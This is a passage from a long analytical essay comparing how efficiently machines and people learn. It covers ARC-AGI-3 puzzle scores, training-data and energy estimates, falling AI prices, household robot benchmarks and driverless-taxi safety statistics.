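The models may also have trained on many games like these. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles. It asked Google's Gemini 3 to solve some without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour, and the model's reasoning used the correct colours anyway. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions.

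Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. That was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and the improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on the genre.

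Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being much weaker overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The two positions are compatible if Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general, and improved more at the kinds of games it had practised.

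The gap between scores on public and private games is another reason for caution. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists a self-reported score of about 99.9 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games, while ARC Prize's own results give it 35 per cent. The two tests may have used different harnesses, so the games may not account for the whole difference. Astra's result is more convincing because it comes from the private games, which are unpublished, and practising on similar games cannot teach a model their particular rules.

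Practice still affects Astra's efficiency by Chollet's definition. If Astra had trained on a million similar games, it would be like Ben at the card table, needing little new experience because it already knew so much. Counting actions in the new game leaves out that training, as well as the years a human player has spent with objects, puzzles and video games.

### Whether the human baseline is fair

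In the spring, critics mostly complained that the scoring was too hard on machines. In a forum post, momom2 objected that the human figures are noisy and that squaring the ratio penalizes below-human performance for no good reason. Someone who takes 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on every level scores only 44 per cent, so a fairly ordinary human solver can also get a low score.

The complaint that the human baselines are noisy is right. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 people completed the final level, which carries the most weight. Under the current rule, the slower of the two sets that level's baseline. Such errors partly cancel out over 55 games, and they matter little when a model scores below 1 per cent or close to 100 per cent.

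Now that models score so highly, the human baseline may be too easy to beat. The testers earned money for finishing games but not for using few actions. They also had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, while models have no time limit on each move. With more time and a bonus for using fewer actions, people might improve on the current median. However, the median excludes everyone who failed to complete a level, so it is harder to beat than a typical member of the public. Astra's result supports the claim that it learns these games in about as few actions as successful human beginners, but doesn't establish that it learns more efficiently than people at their best.

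### How far the games are from ordinary life

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The games also don't advance until the player acts, and a player can restart a level after making mistakes. By contrast, milk heating on a stove can boil over while the cook stops to think. A shopkeeper who orders too much fruit can't undo the order, and may not know for weeks that it was a mistake.

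These differences limit what the result can prove, but the games are still a fairly direct test of whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar system from little experience, because they don't require good eyesight, nimble hands or knowledge of kitchens. In March, the results strongly supported premise 5. Six months later, Astra, a pretrained general model, could work out such systems in as few actions as people, so the sceptic can no longer defend the premise by claiming that such machines always need far more trial and error. Because Astra's abilities depend on its pretraining, the result doesn't show that a machine that starts blank could do the same.

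Kamradt argues that AI agents face much the same demands when they use an unfamiliar website or a company's internal software. The result probably carries over best to these tasks, because software also tends to wait for its user and often has an undo button, unlike a kitchen or a shop.

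## What learning and thinking cost in data, energy and money

Premise 5 concerns everything a machine uses, but the number of actions GPT-6 Astra took in ARC Prize's games does not include what it used in training. The comparison between machines and people also differs greatly depending on whether we measure words, computation, energy or money.

### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank compared the amounts of language that models and people learn from. He estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children in homes with little conversation may hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million words.

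Developers count training text in tokens and often keep the total secret. Kimi K3's technical report is otherwise detailed but omits it, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, does publish its total. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word, the ratio used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

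| Learner | Words | Multiple of a talkative home's five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, quiet home | 6 million | 0.1 |
| Five-year-old, talkative home | 60 million | 1 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 385 billion | 6,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 25 trillion | 420,000 |

A child who heard 12 million words a year would need about two million years to hear DeepSeek's training text. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT.

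These ratios exaggerate how much text a machine needs for everyday competence. DeepSeek's training text includes scientific papers and many languages, and the model learned far more from it than any five-year-old knows. Text is also cheap, so developers have had little reason to use less of it.

### Models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from much less data. The current rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), limit entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. This year's contest adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest's aim as partly scientific and partly practical, since training on trillions of words is expensive.

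Models can learn a lot of grammar within these limits. BLiMP, a standard test, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. GPT-BERT, the winning design in 2024, scored about 86 per cent after training on 100 million words and 81 per cent after 10 million. In *Reading Without a Reader*, an older model trained on 2,300 times as much text as the larger GPT-BERT scored 80.5 per cent. The comparison favours GPT-BERT because the contest entrants designed their models with such tests in mind, but it shows that the older model was trained on far more text than learning grammar requires.

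World knowledge is harder to learn than grammar from so little text. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored about 58 per cent on a test of basic facts about objects, space and people, where guessing scores 50. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split in models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. As the amount of text grew, these models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. Results also varied a good deal between children's transcripts.

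The contest limits the amount of text, but entrants can train their models on the same text repeatedly. In 2024 its organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better. Like the Atari programs that learned from two hours of play, these models partly made up for a shortage of data with extra computation.

### Children speed up

Part of the difference may be that children get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in American English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model assumes that

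odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^*κ*

If *κ* is 1, each month of listening adds as much evidence as the last. If it is higher, later months add more. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose 10 per cent of children say "spoon" at 20 months, which is odds of 1 to 9. At 24 months, the children are 1.2 times as old. With *κ* = 1, the odds are also multiplied by 1.2, and 12 per cent of children say the word. With *κ* = 10.6, the odds are multiplied by 1.2^10.6, or about 7, and 43 per cent say it.

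Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' equivalent of *κ* stayed near 1. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and children also use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate these causes, and parents' reports also reflect how well a child pronounces words.

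The result matters for premise 2 because it suggests that people acquire some of their efficiency after birth. But large pretrained models also learn to learn, in the sense that they can pick up a new word or game from a few examples in their instructions. This ability has typically appeared only after training on far more text than any child hears.

### Whether sight, touch and company count

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing a model's training tokens with the words people hear may be misleading, since people hear words in a rich context. For example, a toddler who hears "hot" while reaching for a pan learns much more from the word than a model does from its three letters.

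Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has often argued that sight reverses the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves have two million fibres and each carries a byte a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, almost exactly the same.

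However, the bytes are not equally informative. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million of them and learns very little. Blind children learn to talk at close to the usual age, so sight can't explain most of the difference in language. It probably explains more of the difference in kitchen tasks, where a person has to know what a full kettle looks like and how a stiff drawer moves.

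A little visual experience can teach a machine some words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore, and on what people said to the child. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the model chose the matching picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Social contact is harder to count. *Models of human learning should capture the complexity of natural communication* argues that children learn from social interactions full of changing cues, which short recordings don't capture well. Adults answer questions, correct mistakes and name whatever the child is looking at. Frank suggested in 2023 that training on human feedback may have played a similar role in teaching chatbots to respond appropriately.

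### Counting evolution as training

Frank's list of explanations also included evolution. If natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, counting only the words a child hears is like counting only the last week of a model's training. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of this earlier training in 2020. She took a typical ancestor to be something like a tiny worm and multiplied three rough figures:

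10²¹ animals alive at once × 10⁴ operations per second each × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 10⁴¹ operations

This is about 10¹⁶ times the computation in DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training run, so if all of it counts towards human learning, people learn far less efficiently than the model does.

The standard reply is that anything learned through evolution has to be passed on in a genome of less than one gigabyte. *The Big Picture* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. Natural selection also gets little information from each life, mainly how many descendants an animal left. The genome is too small to hold the equivalent of 33 trillion tokens, and the ancestors who shaped it never encountered household objects such as kettles.

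The reply is right about knowledge, but a design for a good learner can be short. For example, the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model. The closest counterpart to evolution in AI is therefore the decades engineers have spent trying out designs, and a fair comparison would count both or neither. Evolution's total is also a poor forecast of what machines need, because mutation is undirected, while engineers can test a design in weeks and copy the parts that work.

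### Computation and energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so over 20 years it uses

20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours

The brain's computation is much harder to estimate. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counted signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If reproducing each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

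For a model, a standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the data centre performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per kilowatt, which is plausible for recent chips once cooling is included, the run uses about 9 million kilowatt-hours.

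| | Person, first 20 years | DeepSeek V4 Pro, main training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 400 million | 25 trillion | 63,000 |
| Operations | 6 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 15 |
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 3,500 | 9 million | 2,600 |

The estimate of the person's operations uses Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain. With his lowest figure, the model used about 1,500 times as many operations as the person, and with 10¹⁷ a second it used about a sixth as many. The model's figures leave out failed experiments and later training, but the gap in computation is probably still far smaller than the gap in words. A model processes words quickly and does relatively little computation on each, while a child's brain works all day on about 33,000 words at most.

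Using a trained model takes much less energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. Long answers from models that reason at length use far more. Nidhal Jegham and colleagues estimated in *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) that the most demanding models use around 30 watt-hours for a long request.

Take the job of planning a family's dinners for a week and writing the shopping list. If it takes a parent 15 minutes, the parent's brain uses

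20 watts × 0.25 hours = 5 watt-hours

A typical Gemini request uses about a twentieth of that, and a long reasoning answer uses six times as much. The result also depends on what counts as the parent's energy. The whole body uses about 100 watts at rest, or 25 watt-hours for the job, but hard thinking raises the brain's consumption by perhaps 5 per cent, or a quarter of a watt-hour.

Training adds little to the energy that either the model or the parent uses per task. If DeepSeek's model gives 100 billion answers before the company replaces it, its training energy works out to 0.09 watt-hours per answer. The energy the parent's brain used in its first 20 years works out to about 2 watt-hours per task, assuming 100 small tasks a day for 50 years.

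The model doesn't need a huge amount of computation for the job either. It uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, or 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for 2,000 tokens. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, the parent's brain performs 9 × 10¹⁷ operations in 15 minutes, though it is also handling sight, hearing and balance. The computation a trained model uses for written everyday tasks like this one is not "prohibitive".

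### The falling price of an answer

The price of machine thinking is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Over the past five years, that price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

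How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how recently a score was first reached. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The price of reaching any given score fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI, the research group where Roodman and Bye work, measured prices directly only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier trend.

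There is also some evidence about everyday tasks, which differ from test questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra, released only a couple of months earlier, at about a seventh of the cost.

Commenters on Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, with investors covering the difference, so prices may have fallen more than costs. They added that people who use AI for real work also pay for retries and for a person to check the result, which probably gets cheaper much more slowly.

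### Compared with a wage

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, compared the cost of having an engineer or GPT-5 do an hour's worth of debugging software. An engineer would earn $50 to $100, and GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 if it could do the job.

That condition matters, because a cheap attempt that usually fails may not be cheap. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore compares models with human experts by the expected price of a correct answer:

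cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs 20 cents on average, as long as someone can tell which answers are right.

Long tasks are much harder for AI models. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation posted on an online forum, assumes that a model's chance of success halves for every five hours a person would need to do the task.

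| Length of task for a person | Chance of success | Model's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |

The crossover depends heavily on the five-hour assumption. If the chance of success halved only every 20 hours, the model would complete a 16-hour task 57 per cent of the time, and at $352 an attempt, each success would cost roughly $610 on average. The calculation also assumes that the model starts over after each failure, whereas a person would usually fix the part that went wrong.

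Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the popular claim that models do professional work a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts counts only the computation. It leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the answer and fitting it into the rest of the work. The comparison also depends on the quality of the work. Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own tasks in a November 2026 test, summarised in *Our latest work*, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

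### One training run, many copies

Each child has to learn to cook individually, with an adult nearby, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its computers can hold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once.

As with the trained coffee robot, the training pays off only if people use the skill often enough. Return to the dinner plan, with these assumptions:

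- The parent's time is worth $20 an hour, so 15 minutes costs $5.
- The model produces 5,000 tokens at DeepSeek V4 Pro's launch price of $3.48 per million, which comes to about 2 cents.
- The parent spends three minutes making the request and checking the plan, which costs $1.

Each use then saves 5 − 1.02 = $3.98. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, training the model Kimi K2 reportedly cost $4.6 million. The number of dinner plans needed to recover that is

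4,600,000 ÷ 3.98 ≈ 1.2 million

One family that used the model to plan dinners once a week for 50 years would use it 2,600 times, at a training cost of $1,769 per plan. A million families would recover the training cost in under two weeks.

The reported training cost probably leaves out a lot, such as salaries and abandoned experiments. A much higher figure is Anthropic's spending on computing, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, users would need to save $3.98 about 10 billion times a year to recover the annual cost of $40 billion, or ten times for each of a billion people. That number of savings is too high in one respect, because much of the $10 billion pays for answering requests, which the 2 cents already covers.

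Even if the answer were free, the total cost of using the model would fall only from $1.02 to $1. Nearly all of that $1 is the value of the parent's three minutes, and that time will shrink only when people can trust the plan without reading it.

The calculation also assumes that one skill suits every household. A family with a nut allergy and a broken oven needs a different plan, and the parent has to explain this each time unless the model can remember it.

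### Learning after deployment

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that a basic weakness of current AI is that models learn essentially nothing from experience once they are in use, because their parameters stay fixed. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to stop training. Real life keeps producing cases that weren't in the training data, and larger datasets can't cover them all in advance.

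They propose a machine with three parts, based on how children learn:

- **System A** learns by observing. Infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months, but by nine months they have specialised in human ones.
- **System B** learns by acting and seeing what happens, as toddlers do when they learn to walk.
- **System M** decides when to use each, and which data to learn from. Engineers do this job at present.

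Each system compensates for a weakness in the others. Learning by action alone is slow, because a humanoid robot has 200 to 300 ways to move its joints and can't try every combination. If System A has watched many people open jars, it can narrow the choice to a few sensible grips. System A can't easily tell cause from coincidence by watching, but System B can test for a cause by turning the lid.

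To build such a machine, Dupoux and colleagues would imitate evolution with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns throughout a simulated life. The outer loop adjusts System M and the starting state of the other two systems, keeping whatever makes agents learn well across many lives. This could take an enormous amount of computation. If each life took 10²¹ operations and the outer loop needed a million lives, the total would be 10²⁷ operations, or about 100 times DeepSeek's training run. But engineers would run the outer loop only once and could then copy the resulting learner like any other program.

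The proposal is a research plan, and nobody has built the whole machine. "Essentially nothing" is also an overstatement if it means a model in use can't adapt at all. Astra worked out unfamiliar games by keeping its reasoning between moves, and a model that saves a note about the nut allergy can read it again next week. Notes work well for facts that fit in a sentence, but much less well for a skill such as easing open a stiff drawer, which a person improves through practice without being able to describe it.

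Updating the parameters after each day's work would be closer to how people learn, but networks that learn new tasks one after another tend to forget old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Companies work around this by training a new version on old and new data together. That is slow, but every copy then gains whatever the new version learned, whereas a person who finds a better way to open the drawer improves only their own skill.

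## Physical tasks in homes and on roads

People may rely most on inherited abilities for physical skills such as easing open a stiff drawer, because animals could move and grasp things long before anyone could talk. Premise 5, that a general learner can't acquire people's shortcuts without using too many resources, should therefore hold for physical tasks if it holds anywhere.

### Moravec's paradox

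In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. In 1979, his own robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

His explanation was that natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain has large, refined circuits for them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it. People also use the older skills unconsciously, so nobody can describe them to a programmer.

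Moravec did not conclude that machines would never catch up. He thought they mainly lacked computing power. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that doing the retina's work would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so matching it would take

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This falls within Carlsmith's range for the brain, and a single modern AI chip exceeds it. Robots still can't reliably tidy a kitchen, so a lack of computing power wasn't the only obstacle.

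The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox systematically. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding 7 and 5, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. If they look only at the remaining tasks, whatever is easy for people will seem hard for machines.

Vision is also a counterexample. It is among the oldest skills, yet by 2015 programs could label a standard set of photographs about as accurately as a human tester, years before any program could write a decent essay. These programs had learned from more than a million labelled pictures. No comparable dataset existed for hand movements, so a lack of data might explain the paradox as well as evolution does.

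### How a robot policy turns pictures into movements

A generalist robot policy is a neural network that controls a robot in many different tasks. One that researchers often build on is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, adapted it to a simulated robot with a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras. A policy of this type works in a loop:

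1. An image encoder turns each camera picture into a few hundred tokens.
2. A vision-language model, pretrained on pictures and text, combines these with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, produces a "chunk" of upcoming movements. In Larchenko and colleagues' version, a chunk has 30 steps of 21 numbers each, covering the base, torso, arms and grippers.
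4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The action expert begins with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. In training, it receives movements that a person made, mixed with random noise, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the right movement for one joint is 8 degrees and the random starting value is −4. The direction is 8 − (−4) = 12, and four steps of a quarter each lead from −4 to −1, 2, 5 and finally 8. When the robot is working, the network doesn't have the 8, so it must estimate the direction from the camera images. Starting from random numbers also lets it produce one of several good movements instead of their average. If some people reach to the left of a vase and others to the right, the average of their movements would hit the vase.

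This loop relies on solutions that people demonstrated in advance instead of searching for a plan. They usually did this by teleoperation, steering the robot by hand while a computer recorded the pictures and movements. The BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied 20,000 such demonstrations for its 2026 contest. They cover 100 household tasks, including making microwave popcorn, and last 1,950 hours in total, or nearly 20 hours per task.

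Robot policies described as "generalist" can be less general than the word suggests. Larchenko and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each of the 100 tasks, so users cannot instruct their policy to attempt any other task.

### Where the 12 per cent figure comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The United Nations University has repeated the claim and also calls the tasks "real". However, eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* links the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, on which the top team completed 12.4 per cent of tasks.

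The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the 12.4 per cent success rate under the Robot Learning Collective, the independent team behind Larchenko and colleagues' work, which won the 2025 contest. The organisers tested each policy on 50 tasks, in ten versions of each that the teams had not seen, so the rate represents 62 successes in 500 attempts. Every attempt took place in a simulator.

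The figure is also out of date. The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and cut the time limit from twice to one and a half times the average human operator's time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which completed 41.2 per cent of the official hidden tests. Its policy builds on Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video and movements together. The system processed more than two frames a second, much faster than the earlier Cosmos planner.

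General models can also do some of these tasks without robot-specific training. He and colleagues cite a system that used GPT-6 Astra with notes prepared from the demonstrations. In its developers' own test, the system completed 37 per cent of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, while a human operator needs about six minutes. Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 tasks, on which it scored 0.639, counting partial credit, compared with 0.108 for their own policy. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them, so the gap is weak evidence about the other 86.

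### Unfamiliar tasks and homes in simulation

A robot that scores well on tasks it has practised may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. Three other simulated tests from 2026 compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones.

| Test | What changes | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, multi-step tasks | The task | 16.3% | 3.1% | 19% |
| X2Real, best of four policies | Surroundings, objects and other conditions | 53.9% | 34.3% | 64% |
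| HomeLoop, Gemma 4 31B | The house | 60.3% | 42.0% | 70% |

*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (Ma, Ma and Ma, 2026) describes a policy that learned from 30,000 demonstrations of 300 kitchen tasks. RoboCasa's organisers re-evaluated it on 50 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and it completed 354 of the 1,500 attempts successfully. It succeeded in 48.3 per cent of attempts at single skills it had trained on. On longer tasks, it succeeded in 78 of 480 attempts (16.3 per cent) at those it had trained on and 15 of 480 (3.1 per cent) at those it hadn't.

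The steep drop may partly reflect harder tasks, since the trained and untrained tasks were different. The drop was also measured in only one policy. When Ma and colleagues evaluated the policy themselves, it succeeded in only 8.3 per cent of attempts overall, and nobody has explained the difference.

Their system also includes a small world model, which helps it choose among four proposed chunks of movement. In their own tests, this little bit of planning did not make up for weak movements. It raised successes from 181 to 207 in 2,500 attempts, an increase that could be due to chance.

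X2Real tests whether robots can do the tasks they were trained on when conditions change. The training examples come from a simulated green-screen booth, and the tests vary features such as lighting, table surfaces, objects and the wording of instructions. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes an especially large drop in scores for memory, language and fine manipulation. For one policy on eight tasks, scores in the simulator and on physical robots had a correlation of 0.84, so the simulator is a useful guide to which tasks are hard, though not a replacement for physical trials.

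*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions more than movement. The simulated robot can already walk to a place or pick up an object, and a general model decides what it should do. A smoke alarm, for example, may mean a fire, an overheating pan, a resident cooking dinner or a faulty sensor. The best of six models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. It switched off the stove within about half a second of the alarm, before looking at any picture, whether the cause was a fire or someone's dinner. Like the take-the-best heuristic, it decided on a single cue, but here the next cue would have changed the answer.

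ElMallah and colleagues then tried one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more simulated homes. They kept only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma completed 73, fewer than the 105 predicted from its results in the original house. It had left the cooking resident alone in the original house, but it switched off the stove during cooking in seven of the eight new homes where they tried that task.

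Changing the task seems to lower performance more than changing the surroundings, although the three tests are too different for a strict comparison. Policies perform better with new tables than with new jobs, much as the chess network performed better with shuffled pieces than with 15 knights.

### Physical robots in homes

Physical trials are slower and rarer than simulated ones, but some have produced better results. Figure's pretrained humanoid finished more than half of its tasks in unfamiliar homes. In 2025 Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robot did better in unfamiliar rooms as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 homes it performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms.

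*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports tests of a new robot policy on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings. The tasks included storing things, preparing food and using tools. The new policy succeeded in 139 of 240 attempts, compared with 64 of 240 for π0.5. These results are better evidence that the policy can do tasks at a table than that it can cope with a whole unfamiliar home.

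The same researchers had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. The robot sometimes failed at one of two steps in handling the filter. When its control policy tried again unaided, the robot recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that took account of what the robot had just done raised recoveries to 94 and 82. The policy could already produce the necessary movements, but without a record of its failure it tended to repeat the mistake.

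### Robot programs written by AI

A general model can also write an ordinary program for the robot, test it and revise it. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents do this with a pair of physical robot arms at a workbench. One agent chose what to try next, and the other wrote the code, ran it and looked for the causes of failures. The agents had no ready-made controllers for the tasks.

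The agents produced working programs for seven of eight physical tasks, including folding a towel and stacking five blocks. They took 1.5 hours to first succeed at collecting blocks in a bowl and 45 hours to first succeed at pushing a T-shaped object into position. The eighth task was plugging in an Ethernet cable. After ten days they had no program that could do it alone, though a version that consulted GPT-6 Astra between movements succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts.

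The finished programs clearly amortise the thinking that went into writing them. The block-stacking program takes about three minutes, including putting the blocks back, and needs no language model. An agent that writes its code during the task takes 13.7 minutes and spends 10.6 of them thinking.

In a separate simulated experiment, the agents first wrote programs for 32 tasks without knowing how the test scenes would vary. Wang and colleagues then gave them a "survey", a description of the workspace and the range of positions and angles in which objects could appear, and let them continue. On the same hidden test scenes, success rose in 28 tasks, stayed the same in three and fell in one.

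| Simulated task | Before the survey | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| General pickup | 0% | 74.4% |
| Fasten screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59.1% | 100% |
| Hang mugs | 10.5% | 26.3% |
| Make toast | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Store laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |
| Pick from a conveyor by image | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Swap blocks | 68.2% | 59.1% |

The agents also had extra practice after receiving the survey, so the description may not fully explain their success. If it explains much of it, the result is less encouraging for unfamiliar kitchens, where the robot has no list of how things may vary. A person entering the kitchen already has a rough idea of where the bowls could be.

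### Driverless taxis

Driving is a different kind of test of premise 5, because our distant ancestors did not drive. According to Britain's driving agency, people who pass their driving test have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. At 20 miles an hour, 67 hours of driving is about 1,300 miles. Learners also have at least 16 years' experience of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

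Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020. By then it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and many billions in simulation. Its cars carry laser scanners, radar and cameras, use detailed maps made in advance, and can contact remote staff for guidance. The United Nations University notes that driverless cars now operate at scale in the United States and China, but only in favourable conditions.

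Within those limits, the cars appear to be safer than human drivers. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

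The comparison has several limits. Its authors work for Waymo or with it, and the figure for serious crashes depends on only a handful of cases. Human crash figures come largely from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for them. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The study also can't establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so over this distance average drivers would have had

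56.7 million × 1.26 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.7 deaths

Driving therefore supports the sceptic's view that machines need more experience than people to learn a task, but it is evidence against the sceptic's doubts about what machines can eventually do. Waymo needed over ten years and billions of dollars, and whether that cost is acceptable depends on how many cars it is spread across.

Driving is also an easier physical problem than housework in some respects. A car mostly has to control its steering and speed without touching anything, while a kitchen robot has to control 20 or more joints and wheels at once and touch nearly everything it works with. Roads have markings and rules, and a car that is unsure can usually slow down or stop.

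### Why robots still lag behind people

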